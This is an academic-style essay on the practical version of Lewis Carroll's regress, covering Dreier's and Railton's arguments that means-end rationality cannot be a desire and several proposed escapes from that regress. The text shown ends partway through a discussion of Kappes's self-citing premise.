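# The practical version of Lewis Carroll's regress and whether means-end reasoning can be a desire

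## Lewis Carroll's regress and the terms of the practical question

The practical version of Lewis Carroll's regress is an argument about practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. It concerns someone who has ends, and true beliefs about how to reach them, but never acts on the two together. Since the 1990s, philosophers such as Peter Railton and James Dreier have argued that giving this person a further desire, to take the means to her ends, would not help. If they are right, an agent's readiness to take means cannot simply be one of her desires. Some have drawn large conclusions from this about the authority of instrumental reason and about what it takes to be an agent. The argument is modelled on Carroll's short comic dialogue about logic, and most moves in the practical debate have a counterpart there.

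Charles Dodgson, an Oxford mathematician writing as Lewis Carroll, published the dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" in the journal *Mind* in 1895. A logical puzzle he had published the year before drew immediate replies from logicians, but this one drew none in his lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi 2017, in an introduction with the same title). It is now a classic of the philosophy of logic.

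### The dialogue

The characters come from Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles can never overtake a tortoise because he must first cover an infinite series of shrinking distances. Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* begins after the race, with Achilles sitting on the Tortoise's back. The Tortoise offers him a different course, which most people believe they can finish in two or three steps but which really has infinitely many stretches, each longer than the last.

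Carroll's example is a short argument from the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which shows how to construct an equilateral triangle. Proposition A is the general principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Proposition B is the claim that two sides of a particular triangle are equal to the same thing. Z is the conclusion that those two sides are equal to each other.

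Achilles and the Tortoise agree that a reader of Euclid might refuse to accept Z for either of two reasons. He might grant that Z follows from A and B but doubt A or B. Or he might accept A and B but doubt the hypothetical that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the hypothetical. The Tortoise agrees, provided Achilles writes it in his notebook, where they label it C. Achilles now expects the Tortoise to accept Z. But a reader could accept A, B and C while doubting a new hypothetical, D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise grants D once Achilles has written it down, then asks for E, which has A, B, C and D in its if-clause. When the narrator passes the spot some months later, Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count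 they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

The number of hypotheticals Achilles adds makes no difference. Let L₀ be the list containing A and B. Each round adds to the current list Lₙ the hypothetical "if everything in Lₙ is true, Z is true", which gives Lₙ₊₁. Every list entails Z, because A and B already did, so the additions repair no gap in the argument. But Z is not an item on any list, so a reader can accept everything on a list without accepting Z. Both facts hold after any number of rounds, and for the infinite list that combines all the others. The Tortoise never infers Z from the list, and adding another item to the list is not inferring anything from it.

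### Premises and rules

The usual response is to separate premises from rules of inference. A premise is a proposition, something true or false that a reasoner can accept or reject. A rule of inference is a pattern for getting from some propositions to another. Once C is in the notebook, the rule that would take the Tortoise to Z is modus ponens: from P and "if P then Q", infer Q. Some conclusions need a rule but no premises, since one can suppose P for the sake of argument and conclude that if P then P. But no number of premises yields a conclusion without a rule, so Achilles gets no further by recording as a premise something that could help only as a rule.

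Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, finds this diagnosis in Carroll himself, who wrote to the editor of *Mind* that his paradox depended on distinguishing the truth of a hypothetical's if-clause, the truth of its main clause and the validity of the sequence. But the letter gives only part of the diagnosis, because Carroll calls all three propositions, and Achilles has been writing down just such further propositions about validity. Gilbert Ryle made the modern point more sharply in 1946 when he wrote that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed."

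Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, tries to stop the Tortoise without leaning on the distinction. Each licence that Achilles adds covers the earlier items on the list and leaves itself out, which is what makes room for the next round. Suppose he had offered a licence S that includes itself: "from A, B and S, Z follows". A Tortoise that accepts A, B and S, and then declines to accept that Z follows from the three of them, is declining to accept S, which it has just accepted. (If S is a plain conditional about truth, it falls into Curry's paradox, in which a conditional that refers to itself lets one prove anything, for instance that the moon is green cheese. Simchen gets round this with a pair of licences, each of which cites the other.)

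A defender of the Tortoise can answer that the Tortoise accepts S as a truth but not as a guide to what to do. Simchen rejects this answer because nobody has explained how someone could acknowledge that a licence is in force and yet not regard their own conduct as licensed. If Simchen is right, the Tortoise can no longer doubt that Z follows, but it can still fail or refuse to conclude that Z. Simchen grants this but thinks the Tortoise's position loses much of its interest once it is reduced to a bare failure or refusal. For the practical argument, however, the bare failure is the interesting part.

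### What readers have made of the story

Carroll did not state a moral for the dialogue, and readers have drawn several from it. Engel sorts these into four groups, the most familiar of which distinguishes premises from rules.

Some readers take the story to be about the justification of rules. W. V. Quine used it this way in 1936, against the idea that logical truths hold by convention. Suppose people adopt the convention that any two sentences standing in the modus ponens pattern to a third sentence imply it. To apply the convention to a particular pair, one must reason that every pair of this pattern implies its conclusion, that this is such a pair, and that it therefore implies its conclusion. But this is an inference of the kind the convention was meant to ground, so the derivation is circular. A stronger version of this reading treats the Tortoise as a sceptic about all deduction, as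 Hume was about induction.

Others take the story to be about what it is to grasp a rule. Max Black held that no one could understand and accept both P and "if P then Q" and yet not accept Q. On this view, the Tortoise either does not know what "if" means or is only pretending to accept the premises. Ryle held that knowing a rule is knowing how to do something, and that no amount of factual knowledge is enough for this. Black's claim is more convincing about someone who never draws such conclusions than about someone who misses one of them, since people who understand "if" often overlook consequences of their beliefs.

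Engel's own concern is how reasons can move a mind at all. The Tortoise in the story agrees that C is a truth of logic and still does not accept Z. Engel therefore separates three questions: whether A and B imply Z, whether it is reasonable to believe Z if one has good reason to believe A and B, and, if it is reasonable, what brings a person to believe Z. One can answer yes to the first two, and even fully justify deduction, without answering the third. A stronger premise does not help, for instance that correct reasoning requires one to accept the conclusion of a valid argument whose premises one accepts. The Tortoise can accept that as one more premise and still not accept Z.

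The dialogue is close here to an old dispute about action, in which Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act without a passion. Simon Blackburn, writing for the dialogue's centenary in 1995, imagined a Tortoise who prefers lettuce to souvlaki, knows that the moment of decision has come, and does not choose. Telling it that the preference is right, or rational, adds a premise but produces no choice. Blackburn concluded that deliberation always needs a "brute extra", something outside the control of fact and reason, to end in a decision. Engel objects that, in the logical case, if the extra is mere habit, we lose sight of why the reasons were good. In Engel's view, drawing a conclusion does not depend on a belief about the rule, but it must still exercise a rational capacity. That seems right as a condition on any answer, though it does not settle what the capacity consists in.

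Achilles also mistakenly answers a question about acceptance with a claim about truth. When the Tortoise asks why it must accept Z, he replies that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. Gilbert Harman made the general point that a principle of logic concerns relations among propositions and is not a rule for revising beliefs. The claim that A and B entail Z differs from the claim that whoever believes A and B ought to believe Z.

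The second claim is false as it stands. Suppose a man believes that the shop is open and that if it is open the lights are on, and then sees that the windows are dark. He ought to give up one of those beliefs rather than conclude that the lights are on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* collects further objections. Every proposition entails itself, so anyone would be obliged to believe whatever he already believed, however poor his grounds. And a woman who believes that she is wearing blue socks would be obliged to believe that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, along with infinitely many other useless consequences.

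One repair, which Engel takes from John Broome, lets the "ought" govern the whole conditional: one ought to be such that, if one believes P and believes that if P then Q, one believes Q. The man outside the shop can meet this demand by dropping a premise. The demand and the fact that he holds the premises do not entail that he ought to believe the conclusion.

### Ends, desires and intentions

The practical question needs its own vocabulary, which we can take from an example Thomas Nagel gave in 1970. A thirsty person stands in front of a vending machine, believes that a coin in the slot will get her a drink, and puts one in. Nagel remarked that thirst alone does not make anyone put a coin in a slot. She must also know something about money and machines, and even then, he noted, we lack an account of how the knowledge and the thirst combine to produce the action. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation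 to the Means*, quotes the passage as the start of a long dispute over motivation, but we can describe the case without taking a side.

Her end is the drink. An end is something an agent aims to bring about, whether one calls it a goal, the object of a desire or the object of an intention. Writers differ over whether ends are actions, such as lighting the room, or states of affairs, such as the room's being lit. The means is what she does to bring the end about, so strictly it is inserting the coin, not the coin itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the word broadly, to cover causing the end (flicking a switch to turn on the light), doing part of it (playing one bar of a sonata) and merely meeting a precondition of it (registering for a conference in order to attend).

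A desire is a state with a content that moves its holder towards making that content true. Philosophers often distinguish desire from belief by direction of fit, which PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* describes in terms of function: beliefs function to represent the world as it is, and desires to bring the world into line with them. In this sense, which is wider than everyday usage, a man who drags himself to the dentist has a desire to go. The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire, starts from action and holds that desires dispose people to act. The theory is framed in terms of dispositions because someone can crave a yellow mango while she has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping. The choice of theory matters here because, if a person has no disposition to do anything about getting a drink, this theory makes it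 doubtful that she wants one.

Finlay distinguishes desires to do something from desires that something be the case. A desire of the second kind, such as the desire that the Chicago Cubs win the World Series, may involve no action by the person who has it. The distinction affects how wide the gap between end and means looks. Someone who wants to turn on the light and flips the switch performs a single action, which can be described as flipping the switch or as turning on the light. But when someone who wants to drink puts a coin in a machine, that action can't also be described as drinking.

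Intention involves more commitment than desire. The thirsty person can want a drink and also want to keep her coin without being irrational, but she is irrational if she intends both to buy the drink and to keep the coin, knowing that she cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention distinguishes three forms, which her case can illustrate: at noon she intends to buy a drink later, at the machine she inserts the coin with the further intention of getting one, and she inserts it intentionally.

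On the Humean view of motivation, beliefs move people to act only together with desires. In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden illustrates this with two people who both believe that there is ice-cream in the fridge. The belief gives a reason to act only to the one who wants ice-cream. Pigden also explains Nagel's distinction between unmotivated desires, from which deliberation starts, and motivated desires, which people reach by deliberating. For example, a person's thirst is unmotivated, but any desire she has to put a coin in the slot of a drinks machine because she is thirsty is motivated.

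In the means-end step, someone who has an end and believes something is a means to it comes to be moved to take or intend that means. In Nagel's case, the step goes from the thirst and the belief about the machine to the motivation to insert the coin. The thirst and the belief correspond to A and B in Carroll's notebook. The conclusion that replaces Z is practical, so it is an intention or an action rather than a belief.

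### Means-end coherence

Besides the step there is a standard that an agent's attitudes can meet or fail at a given moment. Someone is means-end incoherent at a time if, at that time,

- she intends to E,
- she believes that she will E only if she now intends to M, and
- she does not intend to M.

She is means-end coherent if she is not in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on instrumental rationality uses a series of cases to show why the wording has to be so exact. A man who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get him there may coherently decline to fly, because he may intend to go by sea. The belief must therefore be about something necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth knows that she will cause pain, but she can pull the tooth without intending the pain, whereas she does have to intend to use her instruments. So the belief must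 be that the intention is necessary, and not just the event. A new student who intends to earn a doctorate need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Joseph Raz noted that, with all these conditions, opportunities for incoherence may be very rare.

Nagel's example needs more detail to be a case of incoherence. If the thirsty person leaves her coin in her pocket, she may be coherent, because there may be a tap round the corner. She is incoherent if she intends to have a drink, believes that she will have one only if she now intends to insert the coin, and does not intend to insert it.

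The means-end principle is the norm against this state, and it raises the same question of scope as the norm about belief. On a narrow-scope reading, anyone who has the end and the belief ought to intend the means. A ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, ought to intend to kill his rival. On the wide-scope reading, he ought to give up the end, give up the belief or intend the means, and any of the three would satisfy the principle. This reading does not imply that he ought to intend to kill his rival, though it has problems of its own.

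A person can therefore be coherent without taking the means-end step. The thirsty person can restore coherence by deciding to go without a drink, and in that case nothing has moved her towards the machine. Someone who gave up every end as soon as she saw what it required could stay coherent all her life without ever taking the step.

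## The regress that arises when means-end rationality is added as a desire

The practical Tortoise is someone who keeps her ends but never takes the means-end step, which makes her a stranger case than someone who drops her ends. The practical regress is meant to show that giving her a desire to take the means to her ends would not help, though it is natural to think that she lacks this desire and that most people have it.

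### Dreier's rule and Ann

James Dreier came to the argument from a question about morality. Many philosophers hold that a moral requirement gives someone a reason to act only if some further condition holds, such as that acting morally would serve something she wants. Hardly anyone says this about taking the means to one's ends. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, describes the common view that once we know an action would effectively serve someone's ends, we need nothing more to conclude that she has reason to do it. But a sceptic can ask whether this requirement, too, gives reasons only to people who want to comply with it.

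Dreier calls the requirement M/E, the means/ends rule. Under M/E, someone who desires to ψ, and believes that she will ψ by φ-ing, ought to φ. (The Greek letters stand for any actions.) The thirsty person at the vending machine desires to have a drink and believes that she will have one by inserting her coin, so she ought to insert it. This "ought" needs to be weak, because she also desires to keep her coin and believes that she will keep it by leaving it in her pocket, so under M/E she also ought to leave it there.

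Dreier's agent Ann does not act on M/E. Her problem is her motivation, not what she would say if asked. Jollimore, who works with a nearly identical principle about goals, remarks that Ann need not acknowledge the principle but must be motivated to act as it requires.

We might try to get Ann to act as M/E requires by giving her a desire to comply with it. We can apply M/E to this desire by replacing "ψ" with "comply with M/E" and "φ" with "insert the coin". Ann desires to comply with M/E and believes that she will do so by inserting the coin, so, by M/E, she ought to insert it. But this already followed when thirst was her only desire, and she did not act. The new desire could move her only if she were someone who acts on desires and beliefs that fit the pattern of M/E, in which case her thirst would have been enough to move her.

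Dreier published the argument in 1997 and returned to it in 2001, both times as part of defending Humean doubts about morality. He took it to show that M/E has a special status among practical principles, a further claim that needs its own defence.

### The version with ends

*On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (Railton 1997) gives a version of the argument. It appeared in the same collection as Dreier's first paper. Railton was looking for reasons that do not depend on the ends a person happens to have. His opponent is a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality and regards her commitment to instrumental rationality as one more end she could drop. Railton replies, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "No, on pain of regress, it cannot be just another end of yours".

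The encyclopedia's own version is simpler. A man has an end E and believes that some means M is necessary for it, but he does not intend M, because he refuses to apply instrumental rationality to his ends. We suggest that he adopt the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires. But he does not apply instrumental rationality to this end either, so he still neither intends M nor gives up E.

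This remedy is a little weaker than Dreier's because this version is about intentions, so the man can restore coherence, and thus meet his new end, either by intending M or by abandoning E. Even if the new end moved him, it would not by itself move him towards M. Ann's new desire at least favours taking the coin, since under M/E only φ-ing would satisfy it.

Jollimore thinks it makes little difference whether we state the principle in terms of desires or goals, given how broadly Humeans use the word "desire". That is right about whether anything moves the agent, but less clearly right about whether she is irrational, since the man in the encyclopedia's example is means-end incoherent and a woman who merely wants a drink need not be.

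The word "refuses" can also mislead, because people usually refuse for a purpose. Someone who withholds her coin to annoy Achilles is taking a means to an end. A practical Tortoise does not make the step from end to means, so she cannot be stubborn in this way.

### The argument in numbered steps

Both versions come to this:

1. The practical Tortoise makes the means-end step for none of her ends.
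2. A desire leads to an action that it does not itself name only through the means-end step.
3. The proposed remedy is a desire with a general content, "to take the means to my ends", which names no particular action.
4. So the remedy stays idle: it does not lead her to take the means to any of her ends.

Premise 1 has to cover all of the practical Tortoise's ends. The encyclopedia repeats John Broome's case of a man in a burning hotel who intends to live, and knows that his only escape involves intending to go through the open window. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames consume him. He is irrational, but so far as we know only about this end. Suppose his daughter is in the street shouting at him to jump, and he takes the means to pleasing her as readily as anyone would. Then a desire to please her will get him out of the window. Rage, grief, depression and distraction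 can all stop people from taking means they know to be necessary, but often only for some of their ends, so a new desire can still help. It can't help the practical Tortoise, because she doesn't take the means to any of her ends.

Premise 1 must also stay true after the treatment. If a hypnotist gave her the desire to take the means to her ends, she might leave the session taking means like everybody else. This would be a cure, but for all we know a session that gave her an unrelated desire would have worked just as well. The argument is about what the desire could achieve by working as a desire, not what might happen to her while she acquires it.

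Because of the restriction in premise 2, she need not be paralysed. If she wants to hum, she can, since humming is exactly what she wants to do and she can do it straight off. If she had a bare urge to put coins into slots, she would insert her coin and a drink would come out, but she would not have inserted the coin to get the drink.

This is also why the remedy in premise 3 has to be general. An urge to insert this coin would not help her tomorrow at a machine that takes only cards, and the aim was to make her someone who pursues her ends, whatever they are. But a general desire has to be connected to the coin. Inserting the coin is a case of taking the means to one of her ends, much as flipping the switch is a case of turning on the light. She still has to be moved to insert it for that reason. According to the argument, this is one more means-end step, in the broad sense in which playing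 one bar is a means to playing a sonata, though critics of premises 2 and 3 have looked for a desire that does not require this step.

### Three rounds at the vending machine

The thirsty person in the table below is a practical version of Carroll's Tortoise. In each round after the first, she gains the desire that is supposed to help and a true belief about how to satisfy it.

| Round | Her desires | Her beliefs about means | The missing step |
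|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1: to have a drink | B1: by inserting the coin I will get a drink | From D1 and B1 to being moved to insert the coin |
| 2 | D1, and D2: to take the means to my ends | B1, and B2: by inserting the coin I will take the means to one of my ends | From D2 and B2 to being moved to insert the coin |
| 3 | D1, D2, and D3: to take the means to the end in D2 | B1, B2, and B3: by inserting the coin I will take the means to the end in D2 | From D3 and B3 to being moved to insert the coin |

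Nothing is wrong with her beliefs in any row. We can suppose that she is an excellent theoretical reasoner who works out B2 and B3 for herself. The step in the last column always ends with the coin and always has the same form, so someone who could make it in round 3 could have made it in round 1, without D2 or D3.

The third round differs from Carroll's dialogue in that D2 already covers itself, as Simchen's licence did. Once she has D2, taking the means to her ends is one of her ends, so D2 is in part a desire to take the means to that. Fulfilling D2 would therefore fulfil D3, so D3 adds nothing. To get a series of distinct desires, we would have to narrow D2 to a desire to take the means to the drink, narrow D3 to a desire to take the means to fulfilling D2, and so on. Letting D2 cover itself ends the series, but she still hasn't put her coin in the machine.

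### Four claims that the argument might support

"Means-end rationality cannot be a desire" could mean several things, and it is easy to argue for one of them and then rely on another:

- **Cure:** acquiring a desire cannot turn the practical Tortoise into someone who takes the means to her ends.
- **Constitution:** an ordinary agent's means-end rationality does not consist in her having a desire.
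- **Explanation:** a desire to take the means does not explain, in general, why ordinary agents take them.
- **Reasons:** a desire cannot give the practical Tortoise a reason to take the means.

The numbered argument is meant to support the claim about cure, which needs all three premises. Strictly, though, the premises establish that claim only for the desire that premise 3 describes. Ruling out every desire requires the further premise that any other candidate either names a particular action, and so gets her to do only that, or has a general content and fails in the same way as D2.

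The practical Tortoise is a counterexample to the claim about constitution. If being means-end rational were simply a matter of having D2, everyone with D2 would be means-end rational. But the person in the second row of the table has D2 and is not means-end rational. This argument again depends on premises 1 to 3, and also on the second row describing a possible person.

Those who accept the doctrine of revealed preference, which was once popular with economists, would deny this. They hold that to prefer one thing to another is just to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it, when offered both. If so, a woman who leaves her coin in her pocket prefers the coin to the drink, and she has no end that she fails to pursue. Hubin (2001) points out in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* that if whatever people do counts as what they most prefer, nobody can fail to do what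 best serves her preferences, so a norm requiring this could never correct anyone. Hubin recommends dropping the doctrine and keeping the norm. We can then accept that a person may fail to act on one end on one occasion, but it is harder to say whether she could fail to act on all of her ends all the time.

The claim about constitution could still be true even if the answer is no. Suppose nobody can have an end without some readiness to take the means to it. Then the thirsty person's readiness comes with her thirst. She has it before we offer her D2, so it cannot consist in having D2. Either way, the readiness is not an additional desire, but the regress does not rule out that it is a feature of each desire she has.

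Brunero (2005) argues against both Railton's and Dreier's accounts of the regress, but his own reading is close to the claim about constitution. He takes the potential for a regress to show that instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. This seems right about what the practical Tortoise lacks, since she has plenty of things to combine but doesn't combine them. But the commitment must then be something other than a desire with a general content, because a standing wish to combine ends with means would be D2 again.

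The claim about explanation does not need premise 1, because it is about people who have nothing wrong with them. An ordinary thirsty person puts her coin in the machine. Someone explains this by saying that she wanted a drink and also wanted to take the means to her ends. By premise 2, the second desire can have led her to put the coin in only through a means-end step from D2 and B2. So the explanation relies on a step of the sort it was supposed to explain. If she can make that step without a further desire, it is hard to see why she would need one for the step from D1 and B1.

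A desire like D2 can still explain particular actions. A man who knows that he lets his plans slide, and badly wants to stop, may put his running shoes by the front door because of that desire. But we understand this explanation only because we take him to be someone who acts for the sake of his ends, and the desire does not explain that.

### Whether the regress is about reasons

The numbered argument is about what the practical Tortoise is led to do, while a reason is something that counts in favour of an action. We need a further premise to draw a conclusion about reasons from the argument, perhaps that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it can move her.

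Dreier's argument, as the encyclopedia reports it, starts from how one person can give another a reason. Normally, I can give you a reason to believe Q by getting you to believe both P and that if P then Q. This does not work on Carroll's Tortoise, which will not apply modus ponens. Similarly, nothing we could tell Ann about ends and means would give her a reason to act, because she does not draw practical conclusions from such things. Dreier infers that one must accept instrumental rationality to be receptive to reasons at all.

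"Giving someone a reason" can mean getting her to respond to a reason or bringing it about that she has one. We certainly cannot get Ann to respond. But perhaps, as Jollimore suggests about the logical case, someone who reasonably believes both P and that if P then Q already has a reason to believe Q, whether or not she responds to it. A man asleep in a burning house, for example, has a reason to leave even though he isn't responding to it.

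Hubin's account of instrumentalism shows that this question has little to do with the means-end step. He defends a view he calls neo-Humean instrumentalism, which combines two theses. The first, which he says nobody disputes, is that reasons pass from ends to means. The second is that an agent's reasons ultimately depend on her contingent states, such as her valuing something for its own sake. Together, they imply that the practical Tortoise has a reason to insert her coin in round 1, provided that she values the drink in the right way. Neither thesis requires that she be moved to act in order to have this reason. On this view, if D2 is also a valuing of the right kind, it gives her another reason that she fails to act on.

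Other philosophers would say that she has no reason in any round, but not because of the regress. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. Quinn could not see how this state gave the man any reason to turn on radios, and he doubted that desires could give reasons if they were only dispositions to act. Hubin agrees about the radios but replies that valuing something involves more than a disposition to act. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, for example, but we don't conclude that they value doing so. Quinn's doubt applies even to someone who takes the means to all her ends. The practical regress doesn't support either side of this dispute, so anyone who makes the claim about reasons has to argue for it separately.

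### Whether the series has to be infinite

Achilles takes more than a thousand steps, but the encyclopedia's practical version adds a single end, describes the addition as futile, and stops. This raises the question of what an infinite series contributes.

Wieland distinguishes two ways of arguing from a regress in *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*, and illustrates both with the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians. Juvenal thought that hiring guardians for an unreliable wife was useless, because guardians are unreliable too.

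In one form of the argument, a set of claims leads to a contradiction. Suppose that everyone unreliable has a guardian and that every guardian is unreliable. Then one unreliable person needs a guardian, who needs another, and so on without end. If the world contains only nineteen guardians, to take Wieland's number, the claims cannot all be true, and we may reject the claim that everyone unreliable has a guardian. In the other form, a proposed solution fails to solve a problem. I want to have someone guarded, so I hire a guardian. But this works only if I first have the guardian guarded, so I hire another, and the same is true of him. So hiring guardians never gets anyone guarded. *Infinite Regress Arguments* calls the corresponding accounts of regress arguments Paradox Theory and Failure Theory.

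A paradox requires the premise that the infinity is unacceptable, and a defender can reply that it is harmless. The argument from failure does not need this premise, because the number of guardians does not matter if none of them does any guarding until another has been dealt with.

The practical regress, as an argument about cure, is a case of failure. The problem is to get the thirsty person to take the means to an end, and the proposed solution is to give her a desire to take them. But this desire gives her another end, and it helps only if she first takes the means to that one. By premise 1 she takes the means to none of her ends, including this one, so D2 is idle, and we can stop there without introducing D3. Likewise, if all of Juvenal's guardians are unreliable, hiring even the first is a waste of money.

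Other regresses do need their later rounds. Wieland (2011) discusses the philosopher David Armstrong's image of someone pressing down a bulge in a carpet, only for it to come up somewhere else. Each press flattens the bulge under the hand, so a person who watched only the first one might think that the method worked. D2, by contrast, does not get the thirsty person at the vending machine to do anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* separates cases in which a regress reveals some other bad feature of a theory from those in which the regress may itself be a reason to reject the theory. The argument about cure is of the first kind, because the proposed remedy relies on the ability that the patient lacks. The later rounds are useful mainly against someone who sees D2 fail and suggests another desire of the same kind. The same is true of the claim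 about constitution, since the person in the second row is already a counterexample to it.

An infinite series matters more for explanation. Suppose people take a means to an end only because of a further desire to take it. By premise 2, acting because of that further desire is taking a means to a further end, which requires yet another desire. So a person who buys one drink must have infinitely many desires. This is a paradox in Wieland's sense, and since people do buy drinks, we should give up the claim that taking a means always requires a further desire.

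A defender might accept that we need infinitely many desires. People arguably have infinitely many beliefs, if we count trivial ones such as that seven is less than eight and that seven is less than nine, and perhaps they have infinitely many trivial desires too. But there is a more serious problem. On this view, the thirst leads her to put the coin in the slot only with the help of a desire to take the means to the drink, which in turn needs the help of another desire, and so on without end. Since every desire in the series needs help from another, even someone who had all of them would have none that could get her to put the coin in the slot.

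## Attempts to find a desire that escapes the regress

The regress is meant to show that giving the practical Tortoise a general desire to take the means to her ends would not get her to take them. A natural reply is that this is the wrong desire to give her, or that the argument underestimates what it can do. Several other desires look more promising, and they challenge different parts of the argument.

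### Agents who fail with only some of their ends

A partial practical Tortoise, like Broome's man in the burning hotel, takes the means-end step for some ends but not for others. Most real failures are like this. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, notes that people readily procrastinate over tasks they regard as worthwhile but difficult. Suppose a woman intends to do her tax return, knows that she must first get out her receipts, and spends the morning cleaning the oven instead. If her sister is coming at six and will ask about the tax return, she may well get out the receipts because she wants to avoid embarrassment.

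D2, the desire to take the means to her ends, might work too. If paperwork is the only end for which she fails to take the means, she can still act on D2, because D2 is not a desire about paperwork. She sees that getting out the receipts would be taking the means to one of her ends, and she gets them out. But if she fails in this way with every end that bores her, and taking the means to her ends bores her too, D2 won't help.

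Suppose someone would make the step for D2 and for no other end. Before she acquires D2, she leaves her coin in her pocket, just like the practical Tortoise. Afterwards she buys drinks, catches trains and files tax returns, each time because doing so is a way of taking the means to one of her ends. Acquiring a desire has led someone who took no means at all to start taking them. To exclude this case, the argument has to define the practical Tortoise as someone who would not make the step for any end, including ends she does not yet have.

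A critic may object that this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, since D2 is one of the ends we might give her. But the practical Tortoise's trouble does not depend on what her ends are about. D2 should therefore be no more effective than thirst unless something makes it an exception, and the critic has to say what that is. The woman whom D2 does cure was ready to act on it before she had it, and this readiness was not a further desire.

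In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Christine Korsgaard argues that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression derail her never really wills an end. If so, nobody could will ends without pursuing at least one of them, and the partial case, in which an agent fails to pursue only some of her ends, is the only possible one. A further desire could then sometimes help with any failure that occurs, but only because the agent still takes the means to some of her other ends.

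### Desires for acts that need no means

The argument doesn't apply to desires for things that a person can simply do, such as humming, though Finlay notes that even these require know-how. So perhaps a desire to do something of this sort could stop the regress. A bare urge to insert the coin is too narrow, because it wouldn't help with any other end.

A better candidate is a desire to make the means-end step itself, which here goes from her thirst and her belief about the machine to an intention to insert the coin. Suppose she can make this step directly, as she can hum, without doing something else first. Then she needs no means to satisfy the desire. She wants to make the step, makes it, and now intends to insert the coin. She needs no further desire, so no regress begins.

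People may not be able to make the step at will, because it ends in being moved to do something, and Finlay doubts that people can start desiring things at will. Forming an intention looks more like an act, since people make decisions. But someone who decides to insert a coin usually does so because she wants the drink, not because she wants to make a decision.

If she can do it all the same, then she has the ability to pass from ends to means but uses it only when she wants to. She is like a good singer who never feels like singing and lacks only the desire to sing. That desire would not be enough for someone who can't hold a tune. If "never makes the step" covers people who could make it whenever they liked, then a desire can cure some practical Tortoises, and the argument holds only for those who lack the ability.

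### A standing desire to take the means

Finlay lists three ways in which desires might explain why a thirsty person puts a coin in a machine. Her desire for a drink and her belief that the coin will get her one may motivate her to insert it simply because human psychology works that way. Or the desire and the belief may produce a separate desire to insert the coin, on which she then acts. Or she may have had a desire all along to take the means to whatever she desires. Finlay notes that natural selection would favour creatures with this additional desire.

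The separate desire to insert the coin does not solve the problem, because acquiring it is the means-end step, or at least most of it. The standing desire is D2 again. The regress appears to rule it out, but we can avoid that conclusion, depending on what we count as a means-end step.

The philosopher Donald Davidson explained actions by combining a favourable attitude towards actions that have a certain property with a belief that a particular action has that property. Finlay objects that this account covers the light switch example but not the vending machine example, because inserting a coin is not a way of drinking. But this objection does not apply to D2, which is a desire for actions that are means to one's ends. Inserting the coin is such an action.

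An agent might fail only with causal means. She flips the switch when she wants to turn on the light, and plays the opening bar when she wants to play the sonata, but when she is thirsty she leaves her coin in her pocket. D2 would correct this, because she would want to take the means to her ends, believe that inserting the coin was a case of doing so, and insert it as readily as she flips the switch.

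Defenders of the regress can reply that their practical Tortoise fails here too. Even when she wants to do a certain kind of thing and believes that some action would be of that kind, she is not moved to perform it. They are entitled to describe her this way, but it makes her much odder. She can do little except hum, because she cannot act on any desire that requires her to recognise an action as being of the desired kind.

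This reply also narrows the conclusion. If the argument works, it shows only that a desire cannot supply the step from wanting to do a certain kind of thing, and believing that a particular act would be of that kind, to doing that act. The regress does not rule out that an agent who can already take that step gets the rest of her means-end rationality from D2.

Ordinary people do not seem to be like this. A very thirsty person will search every pocket for a coin, while a mildly thirsty one gives up after the first. If D2 supplied the motivation, it would be the same desire in both cases, and we would have to explain why it was stronger in one of them. We could change D2 to a desire to take the means to each end with an effort proportionate to how much one wants that end. But if thirst can motivate people to take means, D2 would then only make a thirsty person do what her thirst would have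 made her do anyway.

Someone moved by D2 would also have an odd view of her own action. Finlay observes that a person at the machine, if asked what she is doing, will probably say that she is getting a drink. On this proposal she should say that she is taking the means to one of her ends. People do sometimes act with that aim, for instance when they have resolved to stop neglecting their goals, but hardly ever when they buy a drink. The point about natural selection does not favour D2 over the alternatives either, because a creature whose thirst moved it directly towards water would survive just as well without the additional desire.

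### Desires that apply to themselves

D2 already applies to itself, so the series of desires stops, but the practical Tortoise still doesn't act. A more carefully built self-applying desire might do better, and the literature on Carroll's original regress contains a recent model for one.

Kappes (2024), in *Bolzano’s Tortoise and a loophole for Achilles*, begins with a regress older than Carroll's. In 1837 the philosopher Bernard Bolzano considered whether the complete ground of a truth, roughly everything that makes it true, must include the rule by which it follows from other truths. He thought not, because the rule and the other truths would then need a second rule to connect them to the conclusion, and so on. Kappes finds a loophole in this argument and suggests that Achilles can use it too.

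On Kappes's reading, the Tortoise wants the premises of an argument to include a statement that those same premises entail the conclusion. So Kappes adds a third premise, C, to "P" and "if P then Q". C is the claim that P, if P then Q, and C together entail Q. Like Simchen's self-citing licence, C refers to itself, so the argument needs no fourth premise to state that the first three entail Q.

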